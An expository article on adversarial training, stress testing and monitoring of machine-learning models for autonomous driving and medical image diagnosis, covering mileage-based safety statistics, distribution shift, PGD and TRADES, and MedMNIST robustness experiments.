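# Adversarial training, stress-testing and monitoring of AI in autonomous driving and medical diagnosis

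## Three ways of making a safety-critical model reliable, and what it means for them to transfer

Machine-learning models now help drive cars and diagnose diseases, where a mistake can injure someone. A model's behaviour comes from fitting a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to examples. Because nobody writes its rules by hand, developers cannot check the model by reading them, so they use three indirect methods. Adversarial training means training the model on inputs deliberately made difficult. Stress testing means deliberately changing its inputs or working conditions to find where it fails. Post-deployment monitoring means continuing to measure its inputs, outputs and errors once it is in use.

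Adversarial training, stress-testing and monitoring all produce evidence in one setting about a model's behaviour in another. Transfer is the degree to which robustness gained or measured in the first setting holds in the second. The assumption that it will hold is usually the weakest part of the argument that a system is safe.

### A classifier and a driving system

A diagnostic classifier takes an input such as a chest X-ray or a patient's record and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, that should be higher when disease is more likely. Someone sets a threshold, and the system flags every patient whose score exceeds it. A doctor or nurse then decides what to do about the flag.

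A driving system does three jobs in sequence. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, which the steering and brakes carry out. Some developers train a single network to do all three jobs. Developers also restrict the vehicle to an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to operate.

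The driving system's actions change what it encounters next. If the car brakes late, it faces a different scene a second later, and one small error can lead it into situations that its developers never recorded. The classifier mostly avoids this problem because its score doesn't change the scan.

### What average accuracy hides

Suppose that 1,000 patients take a test, that 100 of them have the disease, and that the results come out like this:

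| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Cleared | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears, here 810 of 900, also 90%. Accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, is 90% as well. But a test that cleared everybody would also be 90% accurate, while missing all 100 people with the disease.

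Moving the threshold trades sensitivity against specificity. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can stay high in a new hospital even if every score is lower there and the old threshold misses half of the patients with the disease.

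This problem is even more lopsided in driving, since nearly every mile is uneventful. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated 36,640 road deaths for 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles driven, in *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026). A car could therefore drive flawlessly for a million miles and still be many times deadlier than the average human driver.

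### How many miles would be enough

The obvious way to show that autonomous cars are safe is to drive them until they have a long enough safety record. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far the cars would have to drive, and most later discussion starts from their calculation.

If the chance of a death in any one mile is p, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. A record of n miles without a death rules out, with 95% confidence, any p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A fleet therefore has to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is below 1 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock write the same relation as C = 1 − Rⁿ, where C is the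 confidence and R is the chance of getting through one mile safely. They used the American rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. Once deaths occur, the precision of the estimate depends on how many there have been. Pinning the rate down to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, and at the human rate 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. Showing an improvement over human drivers takes longer still:

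| What the fleet has to show (figures from Kalra and Paddock) | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures on the way | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

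When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Its successor Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell, and died after another car hit him, according to the incident report described in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). The human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. It raises the upper bound on Waymo's death rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven, or from 1.10 to 1.75 per 100 million miles. The national rate for 2025 was 1.10. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical test on fatal crashes, and it advises against using national averages as a benchmark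 because crash rates differ a great deal from place to place.

The method works for more common events. Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's pessimism therefore still holds for deaths but mostly no longer holds for injuries, though the evidence on injuries came only after the cars were carrying passengers.

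One objection to the calculation is that it ignores everything known about the car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to an engineers' mailing list by someone who co-wrote a later paper on the same problem, argues that developers take many precautions before any car drives, and that the driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence those precautions justify. He concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove even so. Software updates, however, weaken the evidence from mileage, because miles driven by last year's software are, strictly, evidence only about that software. Waymo's totals pool all its releases because smaller portions would have less statistical power.

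The same arithmetic applies to medical tests. To show that a classifier misses fewer than 1% of cancers, a trial needs about 300 patients with cancer and no misses. If 5 in every 1,000 people screened have the cancer, the trial must screen about 60,000 people. Evidence from ordinary use arrives too slowly to be the only safeguard, so developers look for failures in advance. For driving, they can also estimate the frequency of rare crashes from far fewer miles.

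### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Adversarial training puts such inputs into the training itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method what has become its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

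In this formula, x is an input (such as the pixel values of a scan), y is its correct label, and θ stands for all the model's parameters. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets further from the label. The perturbation δ is a change added to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For each input, the inner maximum finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. The symbol 𝔼 averages this worst loss over D, the distribution that inputs and labels come from, though in practice developers average over their training examples. The outer minimum adjusts θ to make that average as small as possible. If δ is fixed at zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

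The method depends on S, the mathematical part of the threat model, which defines what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than a small amount ε. Mathematicians call this set of allowed changes an ℓ∞ ball. On a brightness scale of 256 steps, an ε of 8 would let each pixel become up to 8 steps lighter or darker, which a person would hardly notice.

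The formula also distinguishes clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered inputs, from robust accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack. Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, against the strongest attacks they tried. They considered both results unprecedented at the time. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify unaltered images.

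If the worst loss over all changes in S is small, then no change in S can fool the model on those inputs. This guarantee does not extend to changes outside S, such as a sticker that completely covers part of a sign. It also requires the true inner maximum, which developers look for with a step-by-step search that could miss a worse case. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the resulting losses clustered closely, which is encouraging, though they allow that isolated worse cases could exist. The least discussed restriction is that the formula averages over D, so it covers only inputs from the training distribution plus a perturbation. When a hospital buys a new scanner, D changes, and even a perfect solution of the formula guarantees little about the new images.

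### When the data change

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Formally, the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y differs between training and use. It can differ in three basic ways, which require different fixes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y | X), the probability of a label given an input, stays the same. Waymo's large markets have no appreciable snowfall, so a system whose experience came only from those markets would face covariate shift on snowy roads. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, imagine a prostate-cancer model that developers train on sharp research scans of mostly young men and hospitals then use on scans of older men from weaker scanners. A good model can cope with new inputs that fall within the range of its training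 data, but Castro and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees its performance beyond that range.

The prevalence may change, meaning that P(Y) moves while the appearance of each class stays the same. If 10 people in 1,000 were ill instead of 100, the test in the table above, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, would flag 9 sick people and 99 healthy ones. Only one alarm in twelve would be right, down from half. A pedestrian detector meets the same problem when it moves from a crowded city centre to a suburban road where people rarely cross, and a car that brakes for every false alarm is a hazard to the driver behind. Prevalence varies widely in real medical data. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) lists 36 malignant cases among 78 in the test set from Duke University, 27 among 103 at Emory University, and 447 among 449 in a dataset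 from the company iCAD. Any specificity measured on the iCAD dataset therefore rests on two benign cases. If developers know the new prevalence, they can often correct for it by reweighting the training examples.

The hardest change to repair is one in the relation between input and label, P(Y | X), where the same input now requires a different answer. In most of the United States, a car may turn right at a red light if the crossing is empty, but in New York City it must wait unless a sign allows the turn. In medicine, two hospitals may grade the same scan by different rules. The relation can also change over time, which engineers call concept drift. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (2024) gives the example of models that forecast hospital occupancy. During the COVID-19 pandemic, admissions shifted sharply towards high-risk patients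 while people with milder illness stayed away, and the old relation no longer held. Reweighting old examples does not help here, and Castro and colleagues see little alternative to collecting new labels.

Real shifts usually occur together. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022) recommends dropping the textbook assumption that P(Y | X) stays fixed when P(X) changes, since an unmeasured factor may change both. Combined shifts also create shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. In the prostate example, scanner quality and patient age change together, and Castro and colleagues warn that a model could learn to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk.

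### Testing for shift, and watching for it

Developers usually keep part of their data out of training and measure the model's accuracy on it afterwards. This held-out test set comes from the same hospitals or streets as the training set, so shortcuts the model learned in training also raise its test score. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test is a stress test that uses data from a source or condition absent from training, such as another hospital, scanner or city. Other stress tests deliberately alter the inputs, for example by blurring a scan or placing a simulated cyclist behind a parked van.

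OOD detection runs during use, without labels, and flags an input or a batch of inputs that looks unfamiliar. An OOD test, by contrast, happens before release and uses labelled data to measure performance, such as sensitivity. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024) shows why hospitals might want detection. The study simulated changes in image quality, in patients' other illnesses, and in sex and ethnicity. Performance dropped considerably on lower-quality images and on patients with other illnesses. Clinics may not routinely record either property, so the change could go unnoticed unless software detected it from the images. A flag does not measure harm, though, because the model may diagnose an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar-looking one incorrectly.

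Detection of this kind is one part of post-deployment monitoring, which is needed because no test before release can cover changes that have not happened yet. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (2025) lists new clinical protocols, seasons, and recording errors among the causes of drift in hospital data. Hospitals can measure a model's inputs and outputs immediately, but they can't measure the model's errors until they have the correct label, which may come months later with a biopsy, or never. This delay matters most when the relation between input and label changes, because the model's answers can then become wrong while the inputs look the same as before.

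In driving, too, the current system of collecting crash data is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion, according to IIHS president David Harkey in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). In the same article, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. Aggregate results over 271 million miles can keep improving even if one rare kind of situation goes badly every time it occurs.

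### Four kinds of transfer

A claim that a system is robust usually depends on at least one of four steps from the known to the unknown.

One kind of transfer is from the attack used in training or testing to a different attack. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network that withstands their search will also withstand any other attack that relies on the model's gradients (the directions in which small input changes raise the loss), and their experiments supported this for attacks within the same S. The conjecture does not cover attacks outside S. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that adding adversarial examples to the training data gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack. In the literature, a "transfer attack" is instead an attack prepared without direct access to its target model, often with the help of a substitute model.

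Reliability may also have to transfer from artificial changes to natural ones, such as those caused by fog, a faded sign or an old scanner. Adversarial training can help with natural changes that fall within S, because a model that withstands the worst change in S also withstands every milder one in S. But fog changes the brightness of most pixels by far more than an imperceptible ε, so it generally lies outside S. A developer who expects fog can instead add simulated fog to the training images, but then has to check whether it resembles real fog.

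Results from a simulator or laboratory may not hold in the field. A simulator contains only the behaviour that its builders thought of or recorded, and a laboratory dataset often leaves out the blurred and badly framed images that a busy clinic produces. Castro and colleagues write that most reported results assume that performance on the development test set represents performance after deployment, and that this assumption often fails. Waymo uses simulation to judge a software release before it goes on the road, and describes its crash statistics as a later check on whether that judgement was sound.

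The last step is to infer the reliability of the whole system from that of a component, and this can underestimate or overestimate it. Suppose that a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of video frames. If the misses were independent, ten in a row would practically never happen, and single misses would barely affect a planner that stores the previous second of detections. If low sun causes the misses, the detector misses the pedestrian in all ten frames, and the stored detections don't help. Kalra and Paddock observe that carmakers can test an airbag on a bench because engineers can define and recreate its operating conditions, which they cannot do for a whole vehicle in traffic. A diagnostic classifier is also a component, and even one with excellent sensitivity may not benefit patients if the clinic's internet connection is too slow to upload the images or if nurses have learned to dismiss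 the alerts.

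## Adversarial training of medical image classifiers

The min-max formula for adversarial training requires the worst allowed change to every training image but does not specify how to find it. For a simple enough classifier, one can find it by hand.

Suppose that a classifier reads a scan of 10,000 pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It multiplies every value by a weight, which is either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the products to get a score s. The probability of disease is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). One patient's scan has a score of 1.39, which means a probability of 0.80. An attacker who wants the classifier to miss the disease darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 4/255 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each pixel lowers the score by only 0.01 × 4/255, but together they lower it by

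$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times \frac{4}{255} \approx 1.57$$

The score drops to −0.18 and the probability to 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier now clears a patient it had flagged. A radiologist would probably see no difference between the two scans.

Random noise of the same size, with each pixel equally likely to go up or down by 4/255, would typically move the score by about 0.016, a hundredth as much as the attack. Most of the pixels' effects would cancel out. A classifier that copes well with grainy scans can therefore still fail completely under attack.

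### Projected gradient descent and the training loop

In the linear classifier, the best direction for each pixel depends only on the sign of its weight, so one step is enough. In a deep network, the best direction for one pixel depends on the values of the others and changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several small steps and recalculates the directions each time:

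1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the limit ε.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel. Its sign shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε away from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
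5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

Steps 2 to 4 correspond to the formula

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where Π is the projection and xᵗ is the image after t steps. *Descent* is a slightly confusing name, since the search climbs the loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

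The training loop runs this search inside ordinary training:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network as it currently stands.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce that loss, and go on to the next batch.

The loop has to search again for every batch because the worst change for an earlier version of the network may be harmless to the current one. Step 4 relies on Danskin's theorem, which says that a gradient step computed at the worst input also reduces the worst loss. Mądry and colleagues admit that the theorem's assumptions don't strictly hold for neural networks, partly because PGD finds the worst input only approximately, but the loss fell steadily in their experiments.

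The number of PGD steps affects both a network's measured accuracy under attack and the computation needed to train it. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR10 network with seven steps of 2 brightness levels each and an ε of 8 levels. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered photographs, 56.1% against an attack of one large step, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. Training on one-step attacks takes much less computation, but at larger values of ε it produced networks with no resistance to PGD. Each additional step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so ten-step training takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

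### TRADES

The CIFAR10 network would have reached 95.2% on unaltered photographs with ordinary training, so robustness cost it about 8 points. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made this cost explicit. They split the error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{clean}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

The clean error is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where a small perturbation can change the prediction.

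A toy example shows how accuracy on clean data can conflict with robustness to attack. Suppose a measurement runs from 0 to 1, and "healthy" and "diseased" values alternate in stripes of width ε. A classifier that has learned every stripe makes no errors on clean data, but an attacker can push any value into the neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every value "diseased" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its output, so its robust error is 50%. Real scans are unlikely to alternate this finely between healthy and diseased. A radiologist can still read a scan after a change of four brightness levels, which suggests that an accurate and robust classifier is possible in principle, even if current training doesn't produce one.

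Their method, TRADES, minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in S} D\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

where f is the network's output and D measures how far apart two outputs are. The loss L rewards correct answers on clean images, D penalizes answers that change under attack, and β sets the balance. (Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ for β.) Standard adversarial training, by contrast, uses only altered images and compares the answers with the labels. Because D needs no label, developers can also apply it to unlabelled images, which could be useful in hospitals with large archives of scans that nobody has annotated.

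Raising β on CIFAR10 had this effect:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Going from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4. Going from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only 6 more points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. On handwritten digits, an easier task, clean accuracy hardly changed.

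### Robust and nonrobust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer an influential explanation for this trade-off in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that ordinary training picks up nonrobust features, patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. Suppose scans of sick patients are, on average, one brightness level lighter at the same several thousand scattered pixels. No person would notice, but a network could diagnose quite accurately by adding up those pixels. An attacker who may change each pixel by four levels can replace the pattern with its opposite. A robust feature, such as the outline of an enlarged heart, remains recognizable after such a change.

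Whether a hospital should want a model to ignore nonrobust features depends on what they are. If they come from the scanner or the way a hospital compresses its files, the model should ignore them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes instead that many nonrobust features are small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and are entangled with the features that people use. In a scan, the counterpart might be the fine texture at the edge of a tumour, and a model that ignored it would lose diagnostic information. Some adversarial examples may involve no feature of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network's weights.

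### The Kiel experiments

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested how much medical classifiers rely on nonrobust features. They used five datasets from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images. The datasets contain tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST).

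To isolate the nonrobust features, they first trained an ordinary network on each dataset. For every training image that it classified correctly, they picked a class at random and ran 100 steps of PGD, with an ε of 4/255, until the network assigned the image to that class. They then labelled the altered image with the random class. An X-ray that plainly shows pneumonia might now carry the label "normal". To a radiologist, the resulting dataset would look like the original with scrambled labels, because only the nonrobust features, which people can't see, still match the labels. Finally, they trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

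The new network reached a balanced accuracy of 59.24% on PathMNIST, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where chance is 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class, which prevents a common class from dominating the result. The new network should have done no better than chance if adversarial examples were merely bugs in the first network, so the nonrobust features are real regularities in the data, at least for images from the same source.

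Mouton and colleagues also did the reverse, using TRADES with a β of 5 to train networks that rely mainly on robust features. They tested these networks on clean images, on artificially corrupted images and against AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) recommends AutoAttack because developers who design their own tests tend to overestimate robustness.

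| Balanced accuracy (figures from Mouton and colleagues) | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PathMNIST, clean | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| PathMNIST, corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| PathMNIST, under AutoAttack | about 0% | 57.45% |
| OctMNIST, clean | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| OctMNIST, corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |
| OctMNIST, under AutoAttack | about 0% | 59.00% |

Across the five datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points, and the trained networks kept 57% to 74% accuracy under attack. On corrupted images, it raised accuracy by 8 to 33 points for four of the datasets. On the fifth, PneumoniaMNIST, the adversarially trained network did not do best on corrupted X-rays, and even the network trained only on nonrobust features did well on them. Features are called nonrobust because an attacker can easily reverse them, but they may still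 survive blur or noise.

The ordinary network's 27.72% accuracy on corrupted OctMNIST retinal scans is barely better than guessing, since the dataset has four classes. On PathMNIST, the adversarially trained network did worse on corrupted slides than under deliberate attack. The attack used the worst perturbation that several search methods could find within 4/255, so the corruptions must often have gone far outside that limit. The gain from 24.89% to 45.78% is therefore an empirical finding that could easily differ for other kinds of corruption.

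The trade-off also depends on experimental choices. In Zhang and colleagues' results, a β of 5 was already in the range where each added point of robustness meant a large loss of clean accuracy, and a smaller β might have preserved more of it. Raising ε to 8/255 reduced clean accuracy slightly further. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, which removes much of the detail a pathologist would use, and the networks were trained from scratch instead of starting from a model already trained on other images.

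### Training on the corruptions themselves

The most important comparison missing from the Kiel study is between adversarial training and adding the corruptions to the training images, which takes less computation. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that adding them might shrink the advantage of adversarial training.

The corrupted images came from *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024), which applies corruptions suited to each type of image at five levels of severity. Tissue slides get air bubbles, stain deposits, poor focus and colour changes, while retinal scans get speckle noise, motion blur and low contrast. When Di Salvo and colleagues trained a network on the same corruptions as in the test, its AUC on corrupted images rose by an average of 9.2 points over 12 datasets. When they left one category at a time out of training and tested on it, such as blur, the average gain fell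 to 4.0 points. This was about the same as the 3.9 points from RandAugment, a general-purpose method that applies random changes to images without using medical knowledge.

Knowing which corruptions to expect therefore helps a lot, but most of the benefit disappears if the actual corruption belongs to another category. These gains can't be compared directly with those in Kiel, because Di Salvo and colleagues used a different network, images 224 pixels wide, and AUC, which can stay high when every score drops. Their ordinary network still had an AUC of 92.5 on corrupted tissue slides, which looks much less severe than 24.89% accuracy. To settle which method is better, someone would have to train the same network both ways on the same images, and adversarial training would need to perform better by enough to justify ten times as much computation.

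*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) combines adversarial training with data augmentation. The loss function trains the network to classify attacked images correctly and penalizes differences between its predictions for the original, attacked and contrast-altered versions of an image. The paper compares this method with six others on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound.

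On X-rays, none of the methods that used adversarial examples reduced clean accuracy. Adversarial training alone was the most robust under strong attacks, 3 to 5 points ahead of the combined method, but changes in contrast badly affected its predictions, while the combined method stayed reliable. On mammograms, the combined method did better than adversarial training alone at almost every attack strength, and on ultrasound it lost some clean accuracy. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues call the contrast changes "natural variations", but they produced them in software, and the combined method had trained on the same kind of change. One network can therefore learn to handle both attacks and a known shift. Adversarial training gave no general protection here, which complicates the Kiel result. One possible explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail, which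 helps when blur or noise destroys the detail but not when contrast changes across the whole image.

### Can larger datasets remove the cost?

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) reached a more optimistic conclusion about accuracy in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*. They trained networks on 3,081 slices from knee MRI scans, 6,691 patches from lung CT scans, and 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset. Standard adversarial training clearly lowered the AUC on the knee and lung images, but lowered it less on the X-rays.

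Han and colleagues closed the remaining gap by giving the network two sets of batch normalization layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images, while sharing all other parameters. Batch normalization rescales the numbers inside a network according to their mean and spread in the current batch of images. Clean and attacked images have different statistics, and they argue that normalizing both the same way smooths the network so much that it misses useful detail. With dual batch normalization, the network's AUC, sensitivity and specificity did not differ significantly from those of an ordinary network.

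This result contradicts the one from Kiel less directly than it seems to. Han and colleagues used an ε of 0.005, or about 1.3 brightness levels, which is a third of the limit in Kiel, and a weaker threat model should reduce accuracy less. Their CheXpert test set had only 202 scans, and they counted a difference as significant only if p was below 0.001, so they could have missed a modest loss of accuracy. Pneumonia was an exception here too, as adversarially trained networks were both less accurate and less stable on it. Only 2.4% of the CheXpert images show pneumonia, and Han and colleagues suspect that this was too few. Adversarial training may therefore make classifiers worse at detecting rare diseases even when the dataset is very large.

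Han and colleagues credit the normalization layers for clean images with preserving accuracy and the layers for attacked images with providing robustness. But a hospital doesn't know which incoming scans have been altered, so it can't choose the right layers for each. Unless one setting performs well on both kinds of scan, the network can't provide full accuracy and full robustness at the same time.

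Han and colleagues found a benefit of adversarial training that doesn't depend on attackers. Six radiologists rated saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output, from 0 (useless) to 5 (points clearly to the disease). For X-rays, the ordinary network's maps averaged 0.57, compared with 2.20 after standard adversarial training and 2.69 after adversarial training with dual batch normalization. Training with random noise instead helped much less. These results support the idea that adversarially trained networks use features closer to those that doctors use, but 2.69 is a mediocre score, and they leave open whether such maps improve diagnosis.

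### Attacks outside the training

A network that resists PGD at one ε may not resist other attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit classifier with an ε of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy fell sharply when the attack's ε was slightly higher. The network remained considerably resistant to attacks that limited the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. Digits are an easier case than scans, because nearly all their pixels are black or white, while scans consist mostly of greys.

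Weak testing can make a model look robust when it is not. Some defences only make the gradient uninformative, so PGD fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. Zhang and colleagues list five such defences on CIFAR10 whose robust accuracy was between 0% and 15% under better attacks.

The mammogram results of Martínez-Martínez and colleagues deserve some suspicion for this reason. They trained with a very small ε of 0.15, and the network withstood attacks many times larger. But even the ordinary network stayed above 50% accuracy until ε reached 5, and the adversarially trained one was mostly no more than 5 points better. The researchers suggest that images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels are harder to attack. 20 steps of PGD may also have been too few to find the worst changes in such large images. They plan to test more types of attack, and AutoAttack would be a sensible one to start with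 because it reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks in the Kiel study to about zero.

### Would anyone attack a scan?

The Kiel results leave little doubt that ordinary medical classifiers are vulnerable, but this matters for security only if somebody would exploit it. Han and colleagues suggest two motives. If insurers use a model to approve claims, someone could alter a scan to support a fraudulent claim. A drug company could also alter follow-up scans so that a model classifies tumours as shrinking and the drug appears to work.

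Both schemes require access to the image before the model reads it, and someone with that access could cheat more simply, such as by submitting another patient's scan. An adversarial change has the advantage that the image still belongs to the right patient and looks genuine to anyone who checks. This matters most where the model decides alone. A radiologist who also read the scan would still see the disease, even if the attack fooled the software.

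The attacker also needs to know something about the model. PGD uses the model's gradients, which a hospital's supplier would normally keep private. An outsider could try a transfer attack from a substitute model, but this worked less well against Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR10 network. The network's accuracy was 64.2% on altered images made with a separately trained copy and 86.0% on those made with an ordinarily trained copy, almost as high as on unaltered images. Automated insurance claims therefore seem a more plausible target than bedside diagnosis, and a supplier could reduce the risk by protecting the model and the image files. For most hospitals, adversarial training is worthwhile only if it also helps with unintentional changes.

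### Natural shifts

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that increasing the distance an attacker must move an image, measured as the total change, provably increases robustness to random noise. This is a reason to expect some help from adversarial training, but the review adds that natural shifts often don't correspond to any such distance.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, carried out the classic test on ordinary photographs. They evaluated 204 networks trained to recognize the objects in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and used new photographs from other sources as natural shifts. A better network usually does better everywhere, so they first worked out what accuracy on the new photographs one would expect from a network's accuracy on the old ones. Effective robustness is the amount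 by which a network exceeds that expectation:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

Here β is the expected accuracy, fitted to networks with ordinary training, and is unrelated to the β in TRADES. A network can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice if the training lowered its accuracy on both sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the new photographs due to the special training. Relative robustness is more useful to a hospital deciding which model to install.

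Robustness to attacks had almost no correlation (−0.05) with robustness to a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, and robustness to artificial corruptions had only a weak one (0.24). Adversarial training helped with small changes between neighbouring video frames, where effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. But relative robustness was negative on both, at −8.5 and −0.7 points, because the networks had already lost so much accuracy. The clearest success was on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, where one adversarially trained network was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Renditions preserve an object's shape but change its texture, which may be why robust features helped. Training on more varied data was the only approach that helped across several kinds of natural shift, and its gains were small.

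These networks are old, and photographs of dogs and furniture differ from X-rays. Medical evidence is harder to find because few developers test on outside data. A review of 516 studies of diagnostic imaging AI, cited by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, found that fewer than 6% included external validation. The Kiel networks had what Taori and colleagues call relative robustness of about 21 points on PathMNIST and 33 on OctMNIST, but only for artificial corruptions.

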